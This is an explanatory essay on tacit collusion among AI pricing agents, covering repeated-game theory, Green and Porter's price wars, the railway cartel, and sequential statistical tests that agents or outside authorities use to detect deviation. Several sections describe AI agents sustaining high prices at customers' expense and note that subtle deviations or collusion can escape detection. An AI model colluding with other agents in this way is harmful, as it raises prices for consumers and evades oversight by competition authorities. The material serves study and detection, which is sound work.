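# Detecting tacit collusion among AI agents from their actions: test-then-punish strategies and the cost of false punishment

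## What is tacit collusion between AI agents, and who tests whom?

Tacit collusion is cooperation among competitors at other people's expense. It relies on how they expect one another to react, and needs no agreement or message. Economists developed the idea for markets with few sellers, where each seller may keep its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. Many run on large language models, and firms have begun to let them set prices, bid and trade. Agents that meet repeatedly and can see each other's moves might also collude tacitly, and several research groups have reported outcomes that resemble tacit collusion in simulated markets.

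*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. In its example, two online booksellers sell the same books. Each manager, unaware of the other's plans, installs a program that experiments with pricing rules to increase profit. Profits dip at first, then prices rise and settle at a higher level, and both managers keep the software. The managers have not agreed to anything, and they don't understand the rules that now set their prices.

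United States law treats tacit collusion very differently from an agreement to fix prices. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". The Court also thought it hard to do well, since firms that cannot talk must rely on ambiguous signals and may misread them. When agents randomise their moves, the risk of misreading them can be quantified statistically.

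### One round, and many

Game theorists call a single round of interaction a stage game. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. The stage game in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) is typical: humans and AI agents post prices simultaneously, the lowest price wins all the customers, and ties split them. A smaller game is enough for most of the theory. Two pricing agents, A and B, each post either a High or a Low price, with these payoffs (A's first):

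| | B posts High | B posts Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts High** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 1 |
| **A posts Low** | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Whatever B does, A earns 0.3 more by posting Low (1 instead of 0.7 if B posts High, and 0.3 instead of 0 if B posts Low), and the same holds for B. Both posting Low is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It is also the competitive outcome in the usual economic sense, because each firm's price is the most profitable one given its rival's price. But both agents would earn more if they both posted High (0.7 each instead of 0.3), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

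In a repeated game, players play the same stage game round after round, so what a player does now can reduce its future payoffs. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor β, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works through a simple case. Two firms with equal costs sell the same product and split a collusive profit π, so each earns π/2 a round while the arrangement lasts. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes all of π once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Colluding is worth (π/2)/(1 − β) and undercutting is worth π, so the firms can sustain the high price if β is at least 1/2. With three firms the threshold rises to 2/3, because each firm earns a smaller share by colluding and gains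 more by undercutting.

If β reflects only the interest rate R between rounds, it equals 1/(1 + R), so it would be very close to 1 for software that reprices every day. But a given AI agent may not weigh the future this way, because its training or instructions may have led it to consider only the current round.

According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the threat behind such an arrangement works only if retaliation costs the cheater more than cheating brings in, and if the other firms find it in their own interest to retaliate. Harrington includes this threat in the definition of collusion, saying that firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving. High prices alone don't qualify, because a government price floor would also produce them without any collusion.

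### Who gets hurt

Cooperation and collusion share a formal structure but differ in how they affect people outside the game. The payoff table leaves out those effects. If High is a high price, customers pay more when the agents succeed in keeping it there. If A and B are instead fishing boats and High means keeping to a sensible catch, the payoffs and the threat that sustains the arrangement could be exactly the same, but most people would want it to succeed.

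*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) includes that difference in its definition of collusion. A set of strategies is collusive only if punishment deters deviation and a third party's welfare falls below its level in the stage game's Nash equilibrium. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), which shows how statistical tests can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, takes its motivating examples from benign cases such as financial auditing and anti-doping programmes in sport, where the threat of sanctions keeps firms and athletes honest.

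This makes it hard to study one without assisting the other. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language-model agents, warns that agents may cooperate while disregarding others' interests, for example by colluding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, not just collusion in markets. It also notes that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, which normally depends on whether the parties communicate, may blur when agents can communicate in ways quite unlike ours.

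### When the agreed behaviour is random

So far each agent has had a fixed action to follow. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws afresh each round. Suppose A and B are both supposed to post High with probability 0.8 and Low with probability 0.2, independently of each other. Call this the cooperative profile. (How two agents that never communicate would arrive at the same profile is a fair question. The theory simply starts from a profile they share.)

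Both post High in 64 per cent of rounds, both post Low in 4 per cent, and each is the lone Low in 16 per cent. An agent's expected payoff is

0.64 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.62.

That is about twice the competitive payoff of 0.3. But an agent that always posts Low while its partner keeps to the profile earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, so each agent still has an incentive to deviate.

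Always posting High would earn each agent 0.7, and in a game this small, randomizing lowers their payoff with no obvious benefit. There are better reasons to randomize in real markets, where unpredictable sales, for example, keep rivals and shoppers from anticipating a price.

Because the agents randomise, they may be unable to tell whether another agent has deviated. In the game that Capitaine and colleagues study, each player chooses its probabilities, draws an action from them, and then sees the actions the others drew but not their probabilities. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, because players observe only signals of one another's strategies. If the agents had settled on High every time, a single Low would prove a deviation. Under the 0.8 profile, a Low may be one of the permitted 20 per cent or it may be cheating. An action proves a deviation only if the profile gives it zero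 probability, and here both High and Low have positive probability.

A must therefore judge B on a record. The natural method is a hypothesis test. A starts from a null hypothesis, here that B follows the cooperative profile, and rejects it if the record would be too surprising were it true. Two mistakes are possible. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, so an honest B stands accused. A Type II error is the failure to reject a false one, so a cheating B gets away with it. (Statistics texts such as MacEwan University's *Type I and Type II Errors* write β for the probability of the second mistake. Here β always means the discount factor.)

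Under a crude rule, A watches ten rounds and accuses B if it posts Low five or more times. An honest B posts Low at a rate of 0.2, or twice in ten rounds on average, and reaches five by chance about 3.3 per cent of the time. The rule always catches a B that posts Low every round. A subtler B doubles its rate to 0.4, which raises its payoff from 0.62 to 0.68 and cuts A's to 0.48. The rule misses this B about 63 per cent of the time. With only ten rounds, A can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Lowering the threshold to four Lows cuts the misses to 38 per cent but raises false accusations of an honest B to 12 per cent.

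### Do language models randomise?

A language model seems at first to be naturally suited to mixed strategies, because it produces text by sampling each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same question can bring different answers. Its answers can vary even when the random seed is fixed. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran duplicate copies of simulated markets with identical random seeds and no deviation in either copy. The copies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of model calls on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls through OpenAI's commercial interface, which does not guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer.

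A model can vary its answers without matching a chosen probability. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to pick one of two letters with a stated probability, and none did so reliably unaided. When the stated probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Access to a random-number tool cut the average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less.

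Foster tried probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9 but not 0.8. The results suggest that most of these models, if told to post High with probability 0.8 and given no tool, would post High nearly always. Their play would then be close to a pure strategy, and a Low from one of them would be much stronger evidence of cheating than in the arithmetic above. Some models' choices were also not independent once they could see their own past choices. When asked to choose a named letter with probability one third over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. The theory of random cooperative profiles therefore fits best when agents have a proper source of random numbers, and is only an approximation, possibly a poor one, for other agents.

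### The agents' test and the outsider's test

So far, A has been testing B. A competition authority, a platform operator or a researcher may also be watching, but to learn something different.

The agents know the cooperative profile, and each tests the null hypothesis that the other is following it. The outsider doesn't know the profile, or even whether one exists. It tests the whole group against the null hypothesis that the agents are competing. When A and B both post High with probability 0.8, the agents' null hypothesis is true and the outsider's is false. When both post Low in every round from the start, the reverse holds. A Type I error therefore has different results in the two tests. If A makes one, it punishes an honest partner (a false punishment), and if the outsider makes one, it suspects honest competitors of collusion.

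*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) formalizes the outsider's question. Its null hypothesis is that the observed actions come from some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and the observer need not know which. In each round, the test compares what a player earned with what another action would have earned against the same moves by the others. In the High/Low game, an agent forgoes 0.3 each time it plays High, so an agent that keeps to the cooperative profile gives up 0.24 a round on average. An observer who knew the payoffs would detect this given enough rounds, but an authority looking at a real market would usually have to estimate them.

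Even a correct rejection doesn't show why the agents aren't competing. An agent that always posts High, whatever its rival does, forgoes the same 0.3 as one that posts High to avoid retaliation. Tran and Yu define collusion by enforcement, meaning that rivals' reactions make a deviation unprofitable. They give the example of two firms that both charge 1.81. If one cuts its price to 1.63, the other may match the cut or ignore it, but as long as neither cuts, the price record is the same in both cases.

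Human cartels often leave other traces, such as messages. Harrington, in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, explains that courts are interested in communication because it lets an outsider see why managers price as they do. Agents that collude tacitly leave no such messages, and successful deterrence also keeps the most telling behaviour, punishment, out of the record. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) contains a model in which sellers may miss a price cut but never detect one that didn't happen. If both keep to the collusive price, collusion continues forever and an outsider never sees a punishment.

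With random profiles, however, honest agents will sometimes produce records that look like cheating. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), citing the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, notes that punishment under imperfect monitoring can begin even when nobody has deviated. If an outsider sees a long stretch of mostly High followed by unbroken Low, the switch may be punishment for a real deviation or for an unlucky run of draws by two honest agents.

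## What does repeated-game theory say about cooperation when actions are noisy evidence?

Grim trigger is the simplest strategy that sustains cooperation in a repeated game. Each player follows the agreed profile as long as everyone else does. Once anyone departs from it, all players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The strategy assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that players see one another's strategies exactly. In the High/Low game, A would see B's probability of posting High, and if it were anything other than 0.8, both would post Low forever.

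### How patient the players must be

Economists usually multiply a discounted stream of payoffs by 1 − β, which puts it on the same scale as a single round. On that scale, an agent that cooperates forever gets 0.62. An agent that deviates gets at most the best payoff in the game for one round, then the punishment payoff in every later round. Cooperation is worth keeping if

target ≥ (1 − β) × best + β × punishment,

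which rearranges to

β ≥ (best − target) / (best − punishment).

Here the threshold is (1 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.54. Capitaine and colleagues use this condition when they restate the classic result. It also gives the threshold of 1/2 for the two price-cutting firms in the European Commission report. The condition requires a little more patience than A and B need, because it assumes a deviating agent earns 1, which happens only when its rival posts High. Using the deviating agent's average of 0.86 instead lowers the threshold to 0.43.

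The threat is credible because both agents posting Low is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that would never occur if both agents followed the strategy.

By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each of them more than the punishment does, so this argument does not depend on the number 0.62. Capitaine and colleagues trace the theorem to James Friedman's work in 1971, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended to discounted payoffs in 1986. The theorem allows so many outcomes that it is very little help in predicting what patient agents will do. A and B could also sustain a profile in which each posts High half the time and earns 0.5, or they could simply compete.

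Grim trigger fails when the agents see only each other's draws. If they punish the first Low, an honest pair will stop cooperating within three rounds on average, because at least one Low turns up in 36 per cent of rounds. If they never punish a Low, each does better by posting Low every time. They need a rule between these two, and any such rule will sometimes punish honest agents.

### Price wars without cheats

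Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out a rule of this kind for a cartel. Several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. The price depends on total output and on a random demand shock that no firm observes, so a low price may mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak.

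The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger. For a fixed number of periods after that, regardless of the price, each firm produces its competitive quantity, which is the most profitable one given what the others produce. Then all the firms restrict output again.

A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more immediately, but it makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger and start a price war. In equilibrium, the immediate gain equals the expected loss from the added risk of war. Suppose each normal period has a probability F of setting off a war, a war lasts L periods, and a firm earns m more per period by colluding than by competing. For very patient firms, Green and Porter's equations then imply that the cartel colludes for a fraction 1/(1 + LF) of the time, and that one more war costs each firm Lm/(1 + LF).

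Their numerical example has weekly periods, a weekly chance of war of F = 0.025, and ten-week wars. Such a cartel spends an average of ten weeks in every fifty at war, and the start of a war costs each firm 8m. A firm that could gain m/4 by overproducing for one week will hold back only if overproducing would raise the chance of war by at least 1/32, from 2.5 per cent to about 5.6 per cent.

In this equilibrium no firm ever overproduces. Every firm can work out what the others find most profitable, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand, but they start the price war anyway. Once it is under way, no firm gains by being the only one to stop, because each is already producing its most profitable quantity. And if the firms excused low prices because they knew weak demand was the cause, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all do it. For the same reason, A can't overlook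 a suspicious run of Lows even if it is sure that B is honest, because if B expected forgiveness, it would post Low more often.

Price wars are costly enough that the cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times too, by producing more than a monopolist would. This weakens each firm's temptation to cheat, so the cartel can get by with fewer or shorter wars. Green and Porter thought it logically possible for firms to reach this arrangement tacitly, but they found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because it takes so much coordination.

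### The railway cartel

The best-known evidence comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The cartel operated legally, set official rates and allotted market shares, so its collusion was not tacit. It also had better information than Green and Porter's firms, because it hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who collected detailed data on each railway's shipments out of Chicago (Ellison 2022, *Dynamic Competition*). But its members still had to deter one another from cutting rates, which is the part of the theory that matters here.

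Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain prices and quantities, without switching between collusion and competition. He rejected that hypothesis. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, re-analysed the same 328 weeks. They report that Porter's estimates classify 246 of those weeks as collusive, with no price wars in 1880 or 1883 but price wars during half of 1881. Press reports from the time put the number at 203.

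Mariuzzo and Walsh also replicated Porter's price equation, which adjusts for the quantity carried, the season and the entry of new lines. Their coefficients imply that rates were about 87 per cent higher in the weeks that Porter's model classed as collusive, and about 44 per cent higher in the weeks that the press classed as collusive. The smaller figure is better evidence because Porter's model identifies collusive weeks partly from the prices themselves.

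Real cheating would also make prices switch between high and low, so the switches alone don't confirm Green and Porter's account. Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) examined what set off the price wars and found some support for their account. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison tested four warning signs of cheating based on individual railways' market shares and found little evidence that any of them started a war, whereas unexpected changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached the same conclusion from surprises in New York grain prices. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) instead attributes the wars to the railways' heavy debts, noting that a cartel of express companies, which were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. That comparison involves only two cartels, which may have differed in other ways.

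### Promises about the future

A price war of fixed length is only one possible punishment. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a general method for finding which payoffs players can achieve with noisy public signals. It splits a player's payoff into what the player earns now and a continuation value, which is the expected worth of everything from the next round on. The method assigns continuation values to each signal so that no player gains by deviating now. Some equilibrium of the remaining game must deliver the values assigned to each signal. Their 1990 paper showed that if players can support every payoff in a bounded set using only continuation values from the same set, all of those payoffs are equilibrium payoffs. Theorists therefore don't have to write out complete strategies for an infinite game.

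The High/Low game shows what the promises have to do. A will randomise between High and Low only if they are worth the same to it overall. Since Low brings in 0.3 more at once, A's continuation value after High must be higher than after Low by

0.3 × (1 − β)/β.

At β = 0.9 the difference is 0.033. In an exact equilibrium, every Low therefore leaves A slightly worse off, including the Lows that the profile permits.

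Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*, applied this kind of reasoning to cartels like Green and Porter's. The best arrangement uses only two continuation values, those of the best and the worst equilibrium. After each period, the price determines whether the firms restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst. In a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that milder punishments would be less efficient because, to deter as much, the firms would have to punish after a wider range of prices, which would distinguish less well between good and bad behaviour. This kind of cartel therefore does best to punish severely and only on the most incriminating evidence.

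### Knowing who did it

Firms in Green and Porter's market can't tell from a low price which of them overproduced, so the price war hurts every firm and the lost profit goes to none of them. Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that players can largely avoid this waste if the signals identify who deviated. Their condition, called pairwise full rank, requires that for any two players, the effects of one player's deviations on the signal probabilities be statistically distinguishable from the effects of the other's. Players can then respond to bad evidence by moving future payoffs from the suspect to the others, and with enough patience they can get close to full cooperation.

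*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) works through a prisoner's dilemma that fails the condition. The two players see a common signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if exactly one defects and 0.1 if both do. A bad signal is equally strong evidence against each player, so they can respond only in ways that lower their combined payoff, and they stay well short of full cooperation however patient they are. In this game, mixed strategies raise the best equal payoff from 1 each, the most that pure strategies achieve, to about 1.04. Occasional defections make the signal more informative, because a player's defection lowers the probability of a good signal from 0.8 to 0.1 when the other player is also defecting, but only from 0.9 to 0.8 when the other is cooperating.

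A and B are better placed because each sees exactly which agent posted Low. After a suspicious record from A, they could agree that A will post High for a while as B posts Low. This would reduce A's profit but waste less than a permanent price war. Grim trigger and the statistical strategies based on it omit such refinements for simplicity. Capitaine and colleagues point out that much of the theory of imperfect monitoring proves that good equilibria exist but gives players no procedure to follow, and they want one based on familiar tests.

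### Reviewing a block of rounds

Roy Radner proposed a more practical approach in 1985, from which testing in batches derives. Under a review strategy, players collect evidence over a block of rounds and decide only at the end whether to reward or punish. Suppose A reviews B after every 100 rounds and punishes if B has posted Low 30 times or more. An honest B averages 20 Lows and reaches 30 about 1.1 per cent of the time. If B doubles its rate of Lows to 0.4, it escapes punishment about 1.5 per cent of the time. The corresponding error rates for the ten-round rule in the previous section were 3.3 and 63 per cent, so the longer record is much more informative.

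But a longer review also postpones the punishment. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, puts the longest useful review at about 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 100 rounds at β = 0.99 and 20 at β = 0.95. In a long review, any single action also hardly matters. One extra Low changes the verdict only if B would otherwise have finished on exactly 29, and for an honest B the chance of that is about 0.8 per cent. At β = 0.99, permanent punishment lowers B's payoff by 0.32/(1 − 0.99), or 32 in the units of a single round. The added risk of punishment from an extra Low therefore lowers B's expected payoff by at most 0.25, while the Low itself brings in 0.3 at once. This rule would stop B from doubling its rate of Low but not from posting Low slightly too often.

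### When patience cannot make up for poor evidence

The classic folk theorems fix the quality of the signals and then make the players as patient as necessary. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary. They proved that in any Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals, the average gain that a player forgoes by not deviating satisfies

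gain ≤ √[ β/(1 − β) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the sum, over all signals, of the squared change in a signal's probability divided by that signal's original probability. The payoff variance appears because players can only create incentives by letting payoffs vary with the evidence.

Suppose A and B intend to always post High, but the only evidence of each agent's price in a round is a public report that is wrong 45 per cent of the time. Posting Low instead of High has a detectability of 0.04 and a gain of 0.3, and payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. Under the bound, the agents can't keep to High nearly all the time unless β is at least about 0.9, whereas 0.43 was enough with perfect monitoring. If the reports are wrong 49 per cent of the time, β must be above 0.995.

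In general, when detectability is small relative to 1 − β, no equilibrium does much better than play that ignores the future. When detectability is large and the signals are public, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patient players can again sustain any payoffs that all of them prefer to a stage-game equilibrium. Their bound for small detectability assumes that every signal can follow every action, so it doesn't strictly apply to agents that see each other's actual moves. Detectability is still useful for comparing deviations from random profiles. In the 0.8 profile, an agent posts Low with probability 0.2. Deviating to always posting Low has a detectability of 4, while doubling the rate of Lows to 0.4 has a detectability of 0.25. The smaller deviation brings a quarter of the gain and is one sixteenth as detectable.

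This matters for software that reprices very quickly. Shorter rounds bring β closer to 1, which seems to favour collusion, but each round also contains less evidence if a firm learns about its rivals from its own sales. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that two firms can't collude at all in a market with very frequent moves and continuously accumulating noise. Wolitzky adds that partial cooperation is typically possible when moves are frequent, so the result depends on the details of the market. It also doesn't carry over to agents that can read each rival's posted price. If the rival draws a fresh price every round, faster play gives the agents more evidence per day.

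Large groups face a similar constraint. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), cooperation depends on how the discount rate 1 − β compares with the information available per player. If the signals don't grow more informative as the group grows, patience has to rise roughly in proportion to the number of players. Checking a few randomly chosen players each round, and making only their actions public, is then close to the best use of limited information. Punishing the whole group after a bad total works far worse, because the patience it requires grows exponentially with group size.

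### Private evidence

So far the players have all seen the same evidence. A and B do too, since both see every price, so they can compute the same test and switch to punishment together. If each firm sees only its own sales, the firms may disagree about whether a punishment has begun.

Wolitzky explains why this can undo cooperation altogether. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate in equilibrium, and the errors in their private signals are independent. A player that sees a bad signal will attribute it to noise, because it knows that the other cooperated. It also knows that the other has seen nothing unusual and expects cooperation to continue, so it has no reason to start punishing. But if neither player punishes bad signals, both will cheat. Theorists have found several solutions, such as letting the players announce their signals or having them cooperate at random so that a bad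 signal is evidence of what the other player did. Many of these solutions require players to be exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating.

### Random cooperation and unknown patience

Exact indifference is fragile because it depends on the discount factor β. The continuation values that make A willing to randomise must differ by 0.033 if β is 0.9, but by only 0.016 if β is 0.95. Values chosen for one β therefore won't make A indifferent at the other, and agents rarely know each other's discount factor to two decimal places.

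Cavounidis and colleagues study what they call Blackwell equilibria, in which the same strategies must be optimal for every sufficiently high β. When players see each other's actions, they can mix in such an equilibrium only between actions that give the same payoff in the current round. To see why, write the difference in value between two actions as a power series in β, whose constant term is the difference in current-round payoffs. A player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions, so the series must equal zero over a whole range of β. This requires every term to be zero, including the constant term. The current-round payoffs of High and Low always differ by 0.3, so the 0.8 profile can't be part of any Blackwell equilibrium. Always posting High can be part of one, because grim trigger supports it for every β above 0.43.

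Cooperation is harder to sustain when monitoring is noisier. Cavounidis and colleagues find that with imperfect public signals and no shared randomising device, players in almost all games can use only pure actions or stage-game equilibria. When signals are private and their errors are independent, players in the prisoner's dilemma must defect in every round.

These results concern exact equilibria. Capitaine and colleagues aim only for an approximate equilibrium, in which a deviation may bring a small gain but never a large one. In their test-then-punish strategies, players cooperate until a statistical test finds a deviation. Their running test supports a random profile for every β above a threshold, so the agents don't need to know β exactly. But the agents must be willing to pass up small gains, such as the extra 0.05 or so that B would expect from one more Low in the 100-round review.

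## How can a test be read after every round and still rarely accuse the honest?

A and B may play for thousands of rounds, and after each one A must decide whether B's record still looks honest. A can't simply apply an ordinary 5 per cent test after every round and punish B the first time it rejects, because 5 per cent is the risk of a false alarm from a single test, and each further test adds another chance of falsely accusing an honest B.

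Testing after every round raises the risk of accusing an honest B, even over ten rounds. The earlier rule, a 5 per cent test that accuses B at five Lows in ten rounds, has a 3.3 per cent chance of accusing an honest B. That chance rises to 8.1 per cent if A also applies the matching test after each earlier round, accusing B at two Lows in the first two rounds, for example, or three in the first four.

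The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of looks. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, put the chance of at least one false alarm from a repeated 5 per cent test at 19 per cent for ten looks, 37 per cent for 100 and 53 per cent for 1,000. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. Pocock's test rejects the null hypothesis when the data lie about two standard deviations or more from its prediction. Measured in standard deviations, an honest record's distance from that prediction keeps fluctuating however long the record grows, so it eventually passes any fixed limit.

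Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, but the mistake is still easy to make. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to gather more data. Gauthier and colleagues, whose test of equilibrium uses the betting method described below, compare the practice to p-hacking, the search through analyses for a significant result.

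Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter threshold each time the researcher looks at the data. A researcher who plans ten looks can test at about 1.1 per cent each time and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. For twenty looks, the threshold falls to 0.75 per cent. But the researcher must fix the number of looks in advance, which isn't possible when testing after every round of a repeated game with no last round.

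### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. Suppose A suspects that B posts Low with probability 0.4 instead of the agreed 0.2. A keeps a running product, called the likelihood ratio, that starts at 1. After each round, A multiplies it by the probability of B's action if the suspicion is correct, divided by the probability of that action under the cooperative profile. A Low doubles the ratio (0.4/0.2) and a High multiplies it by 0.75 (0.6/0.8).

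A rejects the hypothesis that B is honest if the total reaches an upper limit, accepts it if the total falls to a lower limit, and otherwise plays another round. Limits of 20 and 0.05 keep the probability of each kind of error at or below 5 per cent.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, show how much data this can save. They test whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of each error. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. Wald's test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. Wald proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer tosses on average.

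For A and B, however, the test has two drawbacks. First, it ends once A accepts that B is honest, so B could start cheating in the next round. A can fix this by dropping the lower limit. The test then either rejects the hypothesis that B is honest or continues forever. Second, A must guess in advance how B would cheat. A can learn from B's record instead, but it helps to see first why the version with a guess is safe.

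### Evidence as winnings

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain such tests in terms of gambling. Suppose A can buy a ticket for 1 unit before each round, and the ticket pays 2 if B posts Low and 0.75 if B posts High. If B is honest, the average payout is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1,

so A can't expect to gain. If B posts Low with probability 0.4, the average payout is 1.25. A starts with 1 unit and spends everything it has on tickets each round, so after any number of rounds its wealth is exactly Wald's likelihood ratio. Great wealth is evidence against B's honesty because bets at fair odds seldom produce it.

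A may never go into debt. A gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss and be sure of finishing ahead eventually, even at fair odds. Without credit, a long enough losing streak will use up the gambler's money before a win comes.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A's wealth is a martingale if B is honest. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is no higher than its present value, so the term also covers wealth from bets at worse than fair odds.

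An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is a rule for stopping that depends only on what has happened so far, such as "stop at B's third Low". Every supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative is an e-process.

The evidence must have the right average at any stopping time, not only in each fixed round, because A can choose when to stop. Suppose A doesn't reinvest, and reports only the payout of its latest ticket as evidence. If B is honest, that payout averages 1 in every round. But if A stops at B's first Low, it will always report 2, even though B is honest. Capitaine and colleagues define an e-process by the fixed-round condition alone, but the process they use is a martingale, so it also meets the stopping-time condition.

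### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor at fair odds seldom becomes rich at any point. Let γ be the risk of a false alarm that A will accept. If B is honest, then

probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/γ ≤ γ.

The proof is short. Suppose A stops betting as soon as its evidence reaches 1/γ, or at round n if that comes first. This is a stopping time, so A's expected evidence when it stops is at most 1. Let p be the probability that the evidence reaches 1/γ by round n. A then stops with at least 1/γ with probability p, and with no less than zero otherwise. Therefore

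p × (1/γ) ≤ expected evidence at stopping ≤ 1,

which gives p ≤ γ. The limit is the same for every n, so it holds however long the game lasts.

A therefore rejects the hypothesis that B is honest the first time the evidence reaches 1/γ, which is 20 when γ = 0.05. A can check after every round, or whenever it likes, and the risk of ever accusing an honest B stays at or below 5 per cent. This guarantee is called uniform Type I error control. The true risk is usually a little lower than γ because the evidence moves in jumps and tends to land above the threshold instead of exactly on it.

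With several agents, each could trigger a false alarm, so Capitaine and colleagues raise the threshold to N/γ for N agents. Each honest agent then has at most a γ/N chance of ever being accused, and the chance that any of them is accused is at most the sum of these, γ. This bound holds even if the agents' records are related. For A and B, with γ = 0.05, the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40.

Capitaine and colleagues suggest that methods controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong, might be less strict when there are many agents. The standard such method for e-values still requires an e-value of at least N/γ to accuse a lone suspect, so it would help only when several agents deviate at once.

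### Learning how B plays

A doesn't need to know how B would cheat. It can use B's past behaviour to predict the next action, and bet on that prediction. Wald mentioned this plug-in method in passing in 1947, and Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund analysed it in 1974. Capitaine and colleagues use it to test agents' actions. In each round, A multiplies the evidence by

(smoothed past frequency of the action B took) / (agreed probability of that action).

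To calculate the smoothed frequency of an action, A adds 1 to the number of times B has taken it, then divides the result by the sum of the number of rounds so far and the number of possible actions. Before the first round, A therefore gives High and Low a smoothed frequency of 1/2 each.

Suppose B posts High, Low, Low, High, Low:

| Round | B's action | Smoothed past frequency | Agreed probability | Multiplier | Evidence |
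|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | Low | 1/3 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| 3 | Low | 2/4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.60 |
| 4 | High | 2/5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 5 | Low | 3/6 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.26 |

An honest B posts at least three Lows in five rounds about 5.8 per cent of the time, so an ordinary 5 per cent test would come close to rejecting. The running test ends at 3.26 for two Highs and three Lows in any order, still far below its threshold of 40.

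The bets are fair because A fixes its smoothed frequencies before it sees B's action. If B is honest, each action occurs with its agreed probability, and its multiplier is its smoothed frequency divided by that probability. The agreed probabilities cancel in the expected multiplier, leaving the sum of the smoothed frequencies, which is 1. In round 2, for example, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × (2/3)/0.8 + 0.2 × (1/3)/0.2 = 1. The bets would still be fair if A used any other forecast based on the past. A poor forecast makes cheating harder to detect but does not put an honest B at greater risk of false accusation.

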